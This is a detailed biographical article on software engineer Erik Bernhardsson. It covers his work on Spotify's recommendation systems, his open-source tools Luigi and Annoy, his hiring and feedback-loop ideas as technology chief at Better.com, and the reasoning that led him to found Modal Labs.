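# The career of Erik Bernhardsson, from Spotify and Better.com to Modal Labs

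## Education in Sweden and the recommendation system at Spotify

Erik Bernhardsson is a Swedish software engineer and the chief executive of Modal Labs, a New York company that rents computing power to firms building AI products. He came to Spotify in 2008 to write a master's thesis and left on 6 February 2015. He then ran the technology team at Better.com, an online mortgage company, from February 2015 to January 2021, and founded Modal in 2021. Most of the public record of his career comes from his own writing and interviews. The Spotify dates come from his farewell post, *Leaving Spotify* (2015), the Better.com dates from the biography on his website, and Modal's founding year from an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Truly Serverless Infra for AI Engineers*.

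### Competitions, KTH and a thesis

Bernhardsson learned to program on a Mac Plus, an Apple computer with one megabyte of memory. It came with HyperCard, a kit for building small multimedia programs, which he found he could write scripts for. He knew no English at the time and learned a good deal of it from code, he recalled in *AI Infra Obsessed With the Developer Experience* (2026), an interview with the venture capital firm General Catalyst.

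In high school, Bernhardsson won the Swedish programming and physics competitions. He also holds a gold medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world programming contest for secondary-school pupils, which awards gold to roughly the top 20 to 30 entrants. As a student he twice reached the world finals of the ACM-ICPC, the main contest for university teams. He has a master's in physics from KTH in Stockholm. Along the way he did several internships, including six months at Google in Zürich, and worked briefly in high-frequency trading. These details all come from his own biography.

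Bernhardsson came to Spotify through friends from programming competitions who had already joined. The company then had about 30 people, and its goal of changing how people consume music "seemed ridiculous at that point", as he put it on leaving. In the Latent Space interview, he said he talked Spotify into a thesis on collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in what many users chose, while knowing next to nothing about it. In six months he built a prototype recommender and wrote a thesis on building a scalable one, and he joined full time after graduating. Naturvetarna, a Swedish union for scientists, named his the master's thesis of the year, according to a Mashable profile that Bernhardsson quoted in *I'm featured in Mashable*.

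To pull data from Spotify's logs, Bernhardsson ran jobs on Hadoop, software that splits a large calculation across many machines. He heard a faint noise in the office each time a job started, and when colleagues eventually began to curse their slow computers, he realized that the "cluster" consisted of the developers' own desktops. The next cluster was a stack of machines on a pallet in the foosball room. His recommendation job kept failing halfway through because sunlight from the window made the top machine crash, until he nailed a blanket over the window. In *A brief history of Hadoop at Spotify* (2014), Bernhardsson calls this his favourite bug fix. A proper cluster of 30 machines arrived in the summer of 2009, and by the time he wrote that history, Spotify had 900 machines in London.

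### Stockholm and New York

Spotify had more pressing needs than recommendations in 2009. Its selling point was playback without delay, and until early that year much of its catalogue was whatever employees had uploaded. So Bernhardsson switched to running the analytics team, as he recounted in *When machine learning matters* (2016). The team ran Spotify's first A/B tests, which show two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compare the results. It also tuned ad delivery and supplied figures for business deals. Bernhardsson himself produced reports for record labels, made PowerPoint presentations and maintained Hadoop. For most of that period, three people did this work.

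According to the website biography, Bernhardsson spent two and a half years at Spotify in Stockholm, managing analytics, and three and a half in New York, building and managing the machine learning team. Counting back from February 2015 puts the move to New York in about the summer of 2011, but the 2016 post says Spotify returned to recommendations only in 2013. Bernhardsson describes the intervening period in his answer to the Quora question *How did Spotify get so good at machine learning?*, which was reposted elsewhere. He writes that until about 2012 machine learning at Spotify "really was just me working on it", mostly as a side project, and that the team grew up between 2013 and 2015. The version in the 2026 General Catalyst interview, in which someone hands him a computer and he spends two years building a recommender, omits the detour through analytics.

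Drawing on Spotify's history, Bernhardsson argued in 2016 that machine learning will not set a company apart in its first five years for most products, because work on basic features is far more useful. Spotify could focus on recommendations once any competitor could easily copy its streaming.

Sources differ on how long Bernhardsson stayed at Spotify. The website gives six years, the Latent Space interview seven, and *Write a ton of code. Don't watch TV* (Coyle, 2015) "5+ years", while the phrase "nearly a decade" also circulates. He started in 2008 and left in February 2015, so he stayed at most seven years and a few weeks. The farewell post's "more than six years" is safe, and seven is fair if the thesis months count, but "nearly a decade" is wrong. Oskar Stål, Spotify's chief technology officer, had told him that he would at some point have to choose between machine learning and the "CTO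 ladder". He chose the ladder and left to head engineering at a small New York startup that became Better.com.

### How collaborative filtering works

The starting point is a table with a row for every user and a column for every track. Each cell holds the number of times that user played that track. The table doesn't describe the music itself, such as its genre, tempo or artist biography. The invented example below is small enough to work by hand, and a dash marks a track the user has not yet come across.

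| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Bo | 0 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Cy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The next step is to factorize the table. This means finding a short list of numbers, called a vector, for each user and each track, so that the dot product of a user's vector and a track's vector equals the play count in their cell. With two numbers per vector, which is enough for this table, the dot product is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. The vectors can be (3, 0) for Ana, (0, 2) for Bo and (2, 1) for Cy, and (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) for the four tracks. Cy's score for Track 1 is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, which matches the table, and the scores for all the other filled cells match too.

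The same arithmetic fills in the blanks. Ana's score for Track 4 is 3 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 3, and Bo's for Track 2 is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0, so the system recommends Track 4 to Ana and leaves Track 2 off Bo's list. This inference works because Cy's listening overlaps with both Ana's and Bo's, which connects the columns.

Real tables never factorize exactly, so a computer searches for the vectors that come closest. It also uses more numbers per vector, often a few dozen. A table of 10 million users and 10 million tracks has 100 trillion cells, but storing a vector of 40 numbers for each user and track takes only 800 million numbers. Because similar tracks get similar vectors, the vectors can also be used to find related artists or choose tracks for a radio station.

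Many people knew collaborative filtering from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict the one-to-five-star ratings that viewers gave films. Spotify had no such ratings, only a record of listeners' behaviour. Bernhardsson wrote in *Implicit data and collaborative filtering* that some people distrusted the approach when he explained it. Play counts are harder to interpret than ratings because viewers can give a low rating to a film they dislike, but a missing play may mean that the listener either dislikes the song or has never heard of it.

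One way round this is to stop predicting counts. Bernhardsson's *More recommender algorithms* (2013) sets out a matrix factorization method, in use at Spotify for some time by then, that treats every play as a choice among all the tracks. If *a* is the user's vector and *b* the track's, then

P(track | user) = exp(*a* · *b*) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is whatever number makes the user's probabilities add up to one. Suppose there were only three tracks and a user's dot products with them were 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the vectors until the plays in the logs become as probable as possible. The order of the plays makes no difference.

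### From one model to many

Spotify's first vector model was probabilistic latent semantic analysis, a method from text processing. It models each user as a mixture of hidden tastes, say 70% of one and 30% of another, and each taste as a list of probabilities over tracks. To get the probability that a user plays a track, it multiplies the user's share in each taste by the track's probability within that taste, then adds up the results. That sum is again a dot product, so the later methods changed how Spotify found its vectors more than how it used them.

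In 2013, Google released word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. According to Bernhardsson, Spotify's team put it into production within weeks. Samuels and Muppalla, two Spotify engineers, later explained the adaptation in a conference talk, *The Evolution of Spotify Home Architecture*. Spotify treated playlists as documents and tracks as words, so tracks that often share a playlist end up close together. In their example, Bach lands nearer to Mozart than to 2Pac. Playlists provide information that raw play counts lack, because whoever made a playlist has already judged that its songs belong together.

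In November 2013, Bernhardsson's *Model benchmarks* compared how well several of the team's methods ranked related artists. Spotify's own vector method was trained on all the log data, more than 50 billion events. The word2vec model was trained on a 5% sample of playlists and used 40 numbers per vector. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, was trained on the order in which people played tracks. Not all of these methods were in live use.

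By the following spring the team was combining models. Each model was trained on its own kind of data, such as playlists, play counts or listening sessions, and had its own definition of a good fit. Their outputs then went into gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees of yes-or-no questions in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The team trained these trees on a smaller, cleaner data set and checked the result on a third. In the Netflix Prize, such combinations had only narrowly beaten the best single models. Bernhardsson's *The power of ensembles* (2014) gives a reason to expect a larger gain at Spotify, where the models differed in their data and aims and so made different errors, more of which cancelled out when the models were combined. He answered those who found large ensembles impractical by arguing that the models can run in parallel, that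 engineers can easily add or drop one, and that a combination suffers less when the underlying data shift. The post reports no measured gain, so these claims rest on his judgement as an engineer.

Spotify ran all this as a nightly batch job, computing fresh recommendations from whatever was in its data warehouse. Bernhardsson called this "kind of cheating" in dbt Labs' *Erik Bernhardsson on the Missing Tool in the Data Team's Toolbox*. Samuels and Muppalla, describing the similar system behind Spotify's home screen in 2016, pointed out that stored recommendations load quickly and that the previous day's list is still available if the nightly job fails. But nothing a listener did during the day had any effect until the next run, and the system also computed recommendations for people who never opened the page.

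### Who built Discover Weekly

The website biography claims that Bernhardsson built the first version of Spotify's music recommendations, "and most of the sauce still powering" them, citing Related Artists, Radio and Discover Weekly as examples. Discover Weekly, Spotify's best-known recommendation feature, gives each user a personalized playlist of 30 songs every week. It launched in July 2015, five months after he left.

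*Commoditizing Music Machine Learning*, a 2016 retrospective by Spotify's engineers, describes how a single tiny team had read the papers, built the models and written the data pipelines five years earlier. The team made vectors for every user and musical item, and handled them with tools that included Luigi and Annoy, both of which Bernhardsson had written. A Meetup announcement lists him as tech lead of the Discovery team and describes matrix factorization as the method behind radio and related artists.

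Several people share the credit for Discover Weekly. WIRED's *How Spotify chooses what makes it onto your Discover Weekly playlist* credits Edward Newett, an engineer who joined in June 2013, with creating its algorithm. Newett had been working on Discover, a page of recommended albums and artists, when he and a colleague decided that a playlist would be easier to use. Spotify's *Tips for Creating a Successful Hack Week* traces the playlist to one of the company's weeks for side projects. Matt Ogle, whom Spotify hired in early 2015 to revive the neglected Discover page, told MEL Magazine that the recommendation engine already existed and that the new idea was to deliver its output as a mixtape.

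In the abstract of *Music Personalization at Spotify*, presented at a 2016 research conference, Jacobson, Murali and colleagues (2016), including Newett, described the Discover Weekly engine as a "scalable factor analysis" of more than two billion user playlists, matched to each person's current listening. This applied the vector approach of the preceding years to playlists, which supports Bernhardsson's account of the lineage, but the abstract does not show who wrote the model. His own Quora answer, from about 2017, is more modest than the biography. He wrote that, as far as he knew, Discover Weekly ran entirely on collaborative filtering, through "a few extensions to word2vec" that the New York machine learning team had built. He had built up that team, but he credited the extensions to the team rather than to himself. Its members included Chris Johnson, with whom he proposed a conference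 panel on Spotify's algorithms, and Neville Li, who worked on data pipelines. Both were giving talks on the system in 2015, as Bernhardsson noted in *Presentations about Spotify music recommendations*.

In 2014 Spotify bought the Echo Nest, a music data company in Boston. RAIN News' *Spotify loses a top Echo Nest data scientist* also credits the company with helping to supply the recommendation tools for Discover Weekly and other playlists. Bernhardsson, however, saw the purchase as mostly a way to acquire talent and thought that very little of the Echo Nest's technology reached the product. Spotify's 2016 account falls between these views, describing Discover Weekly as a result of the larger effort, involving several teams, that followed the acquisition. Brian Whitman, a co-founder of the Echo Nest, co-wrote the conference abstract, but its description of the playlist's engine mentions only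 playlists and listening, not the audio analysis and web crawling that the company also did.

The word "still" is the weakest part of the claim. After leaving Better.com, Bernhardsson told dbt Labs that large parts of the system were his code, "apparently still running it from what I hear". This is hearsay, and other evidence makes it doubtful that the code itself is still in use. Nearly all of Spotify's data jobs were once in Python, but by his own account the company began to see Python's limits in 2012 and eventually moved to other tools. In 2018, as Samuels and Muppalla recounted, it was moving its data systems to Google's cloud and writing pipelines in a new framework. The "sauce" is a fair description if it means the decision to represent listeners and tracks as vectors learned from behaviour, which Bernhardsson made early and largely alone. If it means that he built Discover Weekly,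 it also credits him with work by Newett, Ogle and a team that continued without him.

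## Luigi and Annoy, the open-source tools from Spotify

Spotify's nightly recommendation system had to run a long chain of jobs in the right order and recover when one failed. Bernhardsson co-wrote Luigi, a workflow engine, to do this. The system also represented each track as a vector and had to find the most similar tracks among millions without comparing them all. For this he wrote Annoy, a library for approximate nearest neighbour search, which quickly finds points very likely to be the closest to a given point. Spotify released both tools as open-source software.

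### How Luigi runs a chain of jobs

Without a workflow engine such as Luigi, a team can start each script at a fixed hour and hope that the previous one has finished. If a script fails halfway, it may leave a partial file that the next script reads as complete. Luigi's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, calls the work of handling such problems "plumbing", and the tool is named after the plumber in Nintendo's Mario games. The page lists Bernhardsson and Elias Freider as the main authors and dates the open-source release to late 2012. Its makers built Luigi after a couple of earlier attempts that left them dissatisfied, according to the *Design and limitations* page of its documentation.

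A Luigi user writes each step as a task in Python. The task declares what it requires, what it outputs and what to do when it runs. A simplified version of the recommendation system for one day, 12 June, would have three tasks:

| Task | Requires | Output | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play logs | nothing | the log file for 12 June | nothing, since another system writes the logs |
| Play counts | play logs | the counts file for 12 June | add up the plays of each track by each user |
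| Recommendations | play counts | the recommendations file for 12 June | compute the vectors and write a list for each user |

An engineer asks Luigi only for the last task. Luigi works out the dependencies, then runs whatever is missing. It finds no recommendations file, so it checks for the play counts. That file is missing too, so it checks for the logs, which exist. It then runs the play count task, followed by the recommendations task. Each task takes the date as a parameter, so the same code can run for 13 June and write to different files.

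Luigi decides whether a task is finished by checking whether its output exists. According to Luigi's *Building workflows*, this check is the one method that every output must have. If the recommendations job crashes, the counts file is still there, and the next attempt skips straight to the third task. If everything succeeded, a rerun does nothing. If a crash could leave half a file in place, Luigi would mistake the unfinished task for a finished one, so it makes its file operations atomic, meaning that a file appears whole or not at all.

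This simple rule can leave outdated results in place. Unlike Make, a much older tool for building software, Luigi doesn't redo a step when its input has changed, according to *Example*, a Luigi tutorial on ranking artists by plays. If some logs for 12 June arrive late, the counts will be wrong, but Luigi will treat them as done because their file exists. Deleting only the counts file won't update the recommendations, because their file exists too, so an engineer has to delete both.

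Luigi has no built-in way to start a workflow at a given time, so users rely on a separate scheduler such as cron. Its central server stops two processes from running the same task at once and draws the dependency graph, but it doesn't distribute work across machines. According to its documentation, Luigi's practical limit is tens of thousands of jobs.

Airflow, which Airbnb engineers began in 2014, has its own scheduler and worker processes that run the tasks. Adobe tried several engines for its customer data platform, including Luigi, and picked Airflow for its active community, easy deployment, interface and extensibility. Bernhardsson said in the Latent Space interview that Luigi came before Airflow and did some things better and some worse.

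### How Annoy searches

A system can find the tracks most similar to a given one by measuring its distance to every other track, but with a million tracks, this takes about a million distance calculations for every query. In spaces with many dimensions, no known exact method does much better without using enormous amounts of time or memory, so Annoy does not guarantee that it will find the true nearest neighbours.

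Annoy starts by sampling two points at random and placing a plane exactly halfway between them. The plane divides the points into two groups, depending on which sampled point is nearer. The four tracks in the earlier example had the vectors (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If Annoy samples Track 1 and Track 3, then Track 2 and Track 4 both go into Track 1's group, and Track 3 is alone in the other. Annoy then splits each group in the same way until the groups are small. This produces a tree with a plane at every fork and a small group of points at the end of every branch.

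Annoy originally drew a random plane through the points. Bernhardsson reported in *Better precision and faster index building in Annoy* (2015) that the two-point method made index building four times faster for straight-line distance and gave clearly better results. He explained that data with 200 dimensions often varies mostly along 20 or so. A random plane may therefore split the points along a direction in which they barely differ, whereas a plane between two actual points follows the spread of the data.

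To answer a query, Annoy goes down the tree, testing at each fork which side of the plane the query lies on, and takes the points in the group it reaches as candidates. As Lyst's *Searching for Approximate Nearest Neighbours* (2015) illustrates, a single tree can miss a point right beside the query if a plane separates the two. So Annoy builds many trees, each with its own random planes. If one tree has a 30% chance of putting a given neighbour in the query's group, ten independently built trees will all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). Annoy pools the candidates from all the trees, calculates their exact distances to the query and returns the closest.

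Splitting one million points into groups of about 100 gives 10,000 groups, which takes about 14 levels of forks if the splits are fairly even. Going down ten trees then takes 140 tests, each about as much work as one distance calculation. The ten groups supply at most 1,000 candidates, fewer if some points turn up more than once. A search therefore takes about 1,140 calculations, nearly 900 times fewer than the 1,000,000 needed to check every point. Building the trees takes roughly 140 million tests, because every point passes through 14 levels in each of ten trees. That is as much work as about 140 exhaustive searches, so the index reduces the total work after slightly more than 140 searches.

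Users balance speed and accuracy with two settings. According to Annoy's README, as reproduced on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, they should build as many trees as memory allows and let each query inspect as many nodes as time allows.

### One index for many processes

Bernhardsson built Annoy in a couple of afternoons during one of Spotify's weeks for side projects. When he announced it in *Annoy* (2013), he said he was not trying to compete with existing packages and emphasized memory use. Spotify was searching a couple of million tracks, each represented by 40 numbers. At four bytes per number, five million tracks take up 800 megabytes before the trees are added. A server running eight processes, each with its own copy, would need 6.4 gigabytes.

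Annoy avoids the copies by storing the index in one file and mapping it into memory. A process can read the file as though it were part of its own memory, and the operating system loads each piece from disk when it is first needed. Other processes that map the same file share the pieces already loaded. Eight processes can therefore share one 800-megabyte set of vectors, and a new process can begin searching almost at once. Engineers can also build the index on one machine and copy the file to others.

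This works because nobody changes the file once it is finished. Adding a track would mean placing it in every tree and splitting any groups that became too large, which would alter a file that other processes were reading. Annoy therefore doesn't allow additions after the build. Spotify recomputed its recommendations every night anyway, so building a new index each time was little trouble, but this would be a serious limitation for a shop that adds products all day.

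### Testing Annoy against its rivals

Developers of nearest neighbour libraries used to choose which rival libraries and data sets to test against, which made their speed claims hard to compare. *ANN-Benchmarks* (Aumüller, Bernhardsson and Faithfull, 2018) presented a common test. Martin Aumüller and Alexander Faithfull were at the IT University of Copenhagen, and Bernhardsson was by then at Better.com.

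The benchmark runs each library in its own container, an isolated package holding the program and everything it needs, and by default gives it one processor. The library first builds an index, then answers queries one at a time. The main measure of quality is recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search finds. A search that returns nine of the true ten has a recall of 0.9. Nearly every library can gain speed by accepting lower recall, so the benchmark tries many settings and plots queries per second against recall instead of giving a single score. In the paper's experiments, each setting had five hours to build its index and answer the queries.

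Annoy's strongest rivals were graph methods, above all HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). Turnbull (2026), in *know the two families of vector retrieval*, compares grouping points and linking them to two ways of finding an address. A postal code narrows the search to one cluster of addresses, while streets let you walk from one address to the next. HNSW is like the streets, because it links each point to some of its neighbours and a search follows those links towards the query. Annoy is more like postal codes, except that it divides the points into groups in ten different ways.

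Graph methods were clearly the fastest on most of the data sets. On GLOVE, a set of 1.2 million word vectors, they clearly beat tree methods such as Annoy, and the graph method HNSW was the fastest at every level of recall. On SIFT, a set of a million descriptions of image patches, Annoy and an index from Facebook's FAISS library came just behind the graph methods. Annoy was also consistently faster than two other libraries built on random trees.

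The order was reversed on one artificial data set, where Annoy was the fastest library and HNSW never got above a recall of 0.86. Aumüller and colleagues scattered most of the points at random and planted a small cluster of neighbours around each query. The data had almost no overall structure, so HNSW's usual links between regions did not help it. Real data sets seldom look like this, so the result is more useful for understanding HNSW's weakness than for choosing a library.

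HNSW was fast, but its index for the word vectors took almost five hours to build, compared with about two seconds for the FAISS index, at settings that reached a recall of at least 0.9. The implementation was partly responsible, since FAISS's own version of HNSW needed only 1,700 seconds. The paper therefore presents its results as a comparison of implementations rather than the ideas behind them.

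Annoy's README describes its indexes as "quite small", but in the paper they were relatively large for the speed they delivered. The two statements are compatible because the paper's measure divides index size by queries per second, which penalises slow libraries as well as large indexes. Bernhardsson had helped build the test and Annoy mostly lost, so the results are unlikely to reflect bias in its favour.

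### Where the tools stand in 2026

In 2019, Spotify decided to move away from Luigi. Spotify's *Why We Switched Our Data Orchestration Service* (March 2022, according to the software vendor Acceldata) describes 20,000 daily data pipelines belonging to more than 300 teams. Most of the pipelines relied on Luigi or on Flo, its counterpart for Java. Each team installed Luigi as a library in its own code, so a fix from the central platform team reached users only when they upgraded. The platform team also couldn't see the tasks inside a workflow until the workflow had run.

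Its replacement, Flyte, originally from the ride-hailing company Lyft, moves that logic into a central service. Spotify was running critical pipelines on Flyte by then but still had to migrate the rest. *Spotify cuts quarterly forecast time in half with Flyte*, a case study from Flyte's vendor Union.ai, describes eight Spotify teams using it for financial forecasts. According to Luigi's package page, Spotify runs thousands of Luigi tasks a day, though that wording may be old.

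Luigi is still under development. Version 3.8.0 came out on 6 March 2026, according to CERN's package listing, *luigi 3.8.0* (2026), and a release with bug fixes has followed.

In 2018 Annoy was still powering millions, perhaps billions, of recommendations a day at Spotify, according to Bernhardsson's *New approximate nearest neighbor benchmarks* (2018). Spotify teams began experimenting that year with hnswlib, an open-source version of HNSW. On 25 October 2023 Spotify announced Voyager, a library built on hnswlib and intended to succeed Annoy, which had been in production since 2022. Spotify's *Introducing Voyager* places Annoy "solidly in the middle of the pack" and reports that Voyager is more than ten times as fast at the same recall and uses up to four times less memory, thanks to a format that stores each number in eight bits. These are Spotify's own measurements, but the advantage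 over Annoy fits the earlier benchmark. Voyager's PyPI page now reports hundreds of millions of queries a day.

The security company Snyk rates Annoy's maintenance as inactive and dates its latest release, 1.17.3, to 14 June 2023. Spotify had not archived the code repository as of September 2025, but according to the catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the last recorded change was in July 2024. Ecosyste.ms' 2026 entry, *annoy*, still lists about 1.02 million downloads in a month, though automated systems that reinstall software for every test can inflate such figures.

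Bernhardsson told Latent Space in 2024 that Annoy's way of splitting space was "not that good" but good enough at the time, and that people generally still use HNSW. He added that modern vector databases, which store vectors and search them by similarity, can insert and update entries, which Annoy never could.

At Spotify, Bernhardsson was convinced that vectors would be huge within a few years. It took about nine, he said, and then some 20 startups were building vector databases within a single year. Edo Liberty, chief executive of the vector database company Pinecone, told him he had been afraid that Bernhardsson was building one too. Bernhardsson, who founded Modal instead, was glad he hadn't, saying, "I would have started way too early."

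## Technology chief at Better.com and the decision to found Modal

Bernhardsson had planned to start his own company when he left Spotify in 2015. Vishal Garg, the chief executive of Better.com, persuaded him to spend a year or two there first and learn how to raise money, work with a board and run a business. Bernhardsson stayed for six years, according to *What's Erik up to?* (2021), the post in which he announced his departure.

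### A mortgage lender with almost no engineers

Better lends to home buyers online. When Bernhardsson wrote *Why I went into the mortgage industry* (2017), getting a mortgage in the United States took about 60 days, and the average loan file ran to 800 pages. A loan officer guided the file through the process and earned roughly 1% of the loan, or about $4,000 on $400,000. Better tried to fetch borrowers' details directly from other companies' systems and run them through automated lending rules. It accepted only borrowers with very good credit and took over an existing lender to get the licences it needed.

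Bernhardsson was drawn to the mortgage industry partly because it was dull. He reasoned that talented people had spent 20 years moving into startups and hedge funds, so a strong engineering team would face little competition in mortgages. He was also recruiting at the time, and the post in which he made this argument ends by inviting readers to apply.

Bernhardsson joined Better.com as chief technology officer and one of its first ten employees. He told Latent Space that there was "no tech team", though his CV lists an engineering team of two. By November 2015 the company had six engineers and was a few weeks from launching its product, he wrote in *Looking for smart people*. Four years later, he reported in *We're hiring at Better* (2019) that the technology team had grown from 35 to 60 in about three months. An undated podcast page, Develomentor's *Erik Bernhardsson*, gives a similar figure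 of "roughly 50 engineers". He was managing about 300 people when he left in January 2021, so the team grew about fivefold in his last 13 months. By his rough count, the whole company grew from about 10 people to 10,000 at its peak.

Bernhardsson moved Better.com's older software to Amazon's cloud, built much of the core of its data platform and managed the data team himself for a long time. In 2019 he also ran the product team for seven months. By the end of his time there, the engineering organization had five layers. He still wrote code, adding 646,941 lines over the six years and removing 339,164, but he told Latent Space that he had spent "all my time recruiting".

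### Hiring as a noisy prediction problem

Bernhardsson estimates that he did more than 2,000 interviews at Better, which is more than one per working day. The number is rough, since he had already given about 2,000 as his lifetime total in his 2018 essay *Interviewing is a noisy prediction problem*. He admits there that he was at first very confident that he could judge candidates by asking a couple of algorithm questions, but then noticed that the people who did best in interviews were often not those who did best at work.

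Bernhardsson concluded that an interview is a measurement with a lot of random error, and that a company should design its interviews to predict job performance as well as possible. In his view, the only issue with a question is whether people who can answer it turn out to be better engineers. That applies even to turning a binary tree upside down, a puzzle that programmers often complain about and that no job requires.

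The essay sets this out with four invented candidates, each scored from 1 to 5:

| | Abdullah | Barbara | Chloe | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| System design | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Grades | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| GitHub portfolio | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Performance at work | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The task is to find a weight for each of the first four rows so that each candidate's weighted sum comes as close as possible to the score in the last row. This is linear regression. Here the weights 4/11, 5/11, −3/11 and 7/11 reproduce every job score exactly. For example, Abdullah gets (20 + 20 − 6 + 21) / 11 = 5.

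The perfect fit is worthless because four weights can almost always be made to fit four people. The negative weight also implies that good grades make someone a worse engineer, but that is an accident of these numbers. Real companies have a similar problem because they have complete data only for the people they hired. Bernhardsson therefore advises companies to assume that no interview has a negative weight and to cover many different topics, some of which will turn out to be useful.

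Covering many topics also reduces the error in assessing a candidate. Suppose that a rating based on one answer is off by about one point. If the errors are independent, the average of 20 ratings is off by about 0.22 points (one divided by the square root of 20). If all 20 questions test the same narrow skill, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 0.72 points. Bernhardsson had made the same argument for combining recommendation models at Spotify.

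In interviews, Bernhardsson avoided hour-long problems that depend on a single insight, because they show little more than whether the candidate had it. He preferred to print out 10 to 15 snippets of code, database queries and system commands, then ask what each did and whether it had bugs. Each question took a minute or two. He wanted candidates to do 80–90% of the talking, and he took them to lunch without grading them on it. He distrusted take-home projects, which put people with families at a disadvantage, so he used them only for a few roles, limited them to three to five hours and paid for the work.

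Bernhardsson wanted every candidate to get roughly the same questions, which makes it harder for interviewers to go easy on people they like. He also asked himself what would change his mind about a candidate, and switched topics to look for it. To check the process, he suggested imagining the company's best engineers going through it, and changing it if they would fail.

His hiring advice depends on the size of the company. A firm like Google can withstand some bad hires, so it can rely on the few tests that predict best on average. A bad hire can derail a small startup, so a startup should reduce its risk by spending ten minutes on each of many subjects.

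The essay's evidence is weaker than its logic. It gives no figures from Better, and the weak link between interviews and job performance may be partly a result of selection. A company sees the job performance of only the people it hired, nearly all of whom interviewed well, and a real relationship is hard to detect when the scores barely differ. Selection can even make a positive relationship look negative. Someone who has never won a programming contest may get hired only if they are strong in other ways, while a contest winner may get in without those strengths. Contest winners could then do worse than their colleagues even if contest skill helps across all applicants. Bernhardsson mentions that Google found such a negative correlation among its own staff.

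A month after publishing the essay, he added a note about a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, which corrected for this selection. In it, structured and unstructured interviews were about equally predictive, whereas he had called unstructured ones "almost useless". He suggested that they might be informative after all, but that people give them too much weight. The case for many short, varied questions still holds, because it depends on how errors average out. In 2026 he told General Catalyst that intelligence is easier to judge than most qualities, and that whether someone will work hard is the hardest to predict. He relies more on references for that.

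### Short feedback loops

Bernhardsson's other main idea from these years concerns the feedback loop, the time between changing code and seeing what the change does. In a post listed under *Articles tagged with Posts* on his blog, he wrote that he had built Better's technology team for fast iteration "above almost everything else". After leaving Better, he wrote in *What I have been working on* that fast feedback loops are the one thing that makes engineers productive.

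If an engineer needs 20 attempts to fix a fault, the total wait is less than two minutes when each result takes five seconds, but more than three hours when each takes ten minutes. During the ten-minute waits, the engineer will probably start something else and lose track of the problem.

Software work contains several such loops, one inside another. An engineer can run code in seconds, a full set of tests may take minutes, and a release to customers may take days. Mistakes waste more time in the slower loops, so Bernhardsson recommends catching problems in the fastest loop possible. By February 2017 his team had released 5,000 small changes, while big banks, he wrote, typically released new versions of their software every six months. Neither comparison shows how much of Better's early progress came from speed, and a bank has more to lose from a faulty release than a young startup does.

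### Leaving before the collapse

Diane Yu took over the technology team on 1 January 2021. Bernhardsson announced his departure on 1 April with an April Fools' joke that he was joining Oracle to work on blockchains for shipping companies. His real reason was that he would never start a company unless he did it then. He predicted that Better would "keep being super successful". He remained a senior adviser for a time, according to the description of a podcast by Asparouhov.

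Better's mass layoffs and stock market listing came after Bernhardsson had stepped down. Martinez's *Better replaces Vishal Garg, taps hedge fund boss as CEO* (2026) describes a "massive downsizing" under Garg and a notorious mass firing over Zoom. In February 2024, Bernhardsson told Latent Space that the company had done very well for a while and then "kind of collapsed". He said it was back to about 1,000 people and had gone public a few months earlier, which he found "kind of crazy". According to Martinez's *Vishal Garg wins shareholder support for Better comeback* (2026), Better replaced Garg as chief executive in August 2026, and by 30 September he had won shareholder support for reshaping the board, though the company had not yet formally accepted the result.

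### What data teams lacked

By April 2021, Bernhardsson knew he wanted to build tools for data teams, but he didn't know which tools. By then, many startups had 20% or more of their technology staff working on data. He thought better tools had made other engineers about ten times as productive over the previous decade, while data teams still wasted hours writing configuration files and waiting for jobs to finish. He was prototyping solutions to several of these problems, and his interests included workflow scheduling, charts and a better way to combine Python with SQL, the standard database language.

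He first thought of building a better Luigi, but then realized that "you have to nail code execution first", as he put it in Amplify Partners' *Solving Technical Problems To Help AI Teams Move Up The Stack* (2025). Luigi determines which job should run next, but the job still needs a machine to run on. Many companies used Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers across a group of machines. Bernhardsson thought it worked reasonably well for the servers behind websites but badly for data teams, whose needs differ.

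Data teams need real data while they are still writing code. An engineer can test a login page with a made-up user, but can't learn how a recommendation model will perform by training it on ten made-up listeners. Many companies strictly separate the machines engineers experiment on from the production systems that hold customers' data. This protects the live service but deprives data teams of their fastest feedback loop. To try a change in the cloud, they had to build a container, upload it, start the job and download the logs. Bernhardsson estimated that this took a few minutes if they were lucky and a few hours if they were not.

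They also need computing power in bursts. If the work divides evenly, 100 machines can do in six minutes what takes one machine ten hours. But a team that keeps 100 machines for one such job a day leaves them idle more than 99% of the time. Modal's co-founder Akshat Bubna said in Latent Space's *Why AI Infrastructure must evolve for Agent Experience* that Kubernetes was designed for slower changes in demand.

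Some jobs also need GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, or far more memory than a web server has. Bernhardsson had seen data scientists at many companies ask the Kubernetes team for GPUs and be told it was too complicated. Machine learning code tends to depend on particular versions of many packages, which often conflict, so one shared container rarely suits everyone. Companies responded by each building internal software on top of Kubernetes to solve much the same problems.

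### A wishlist for the cloud

On 19 April 2021, less than three weeks after announcing his departure, Bernhardsson published *Software infrastructure 2.0*, subtitled "a wishlist". He mainly wanted "truly serverless" computing, in which customers would never have to reserve machines in advance or pay for idle ones. He also thought they shouldn't have to think about clusters, since the cloud provider already has a large pool of machines. He objected to vendors who used "serverless" for an ordinary virtual machine that sleeps between tasks.

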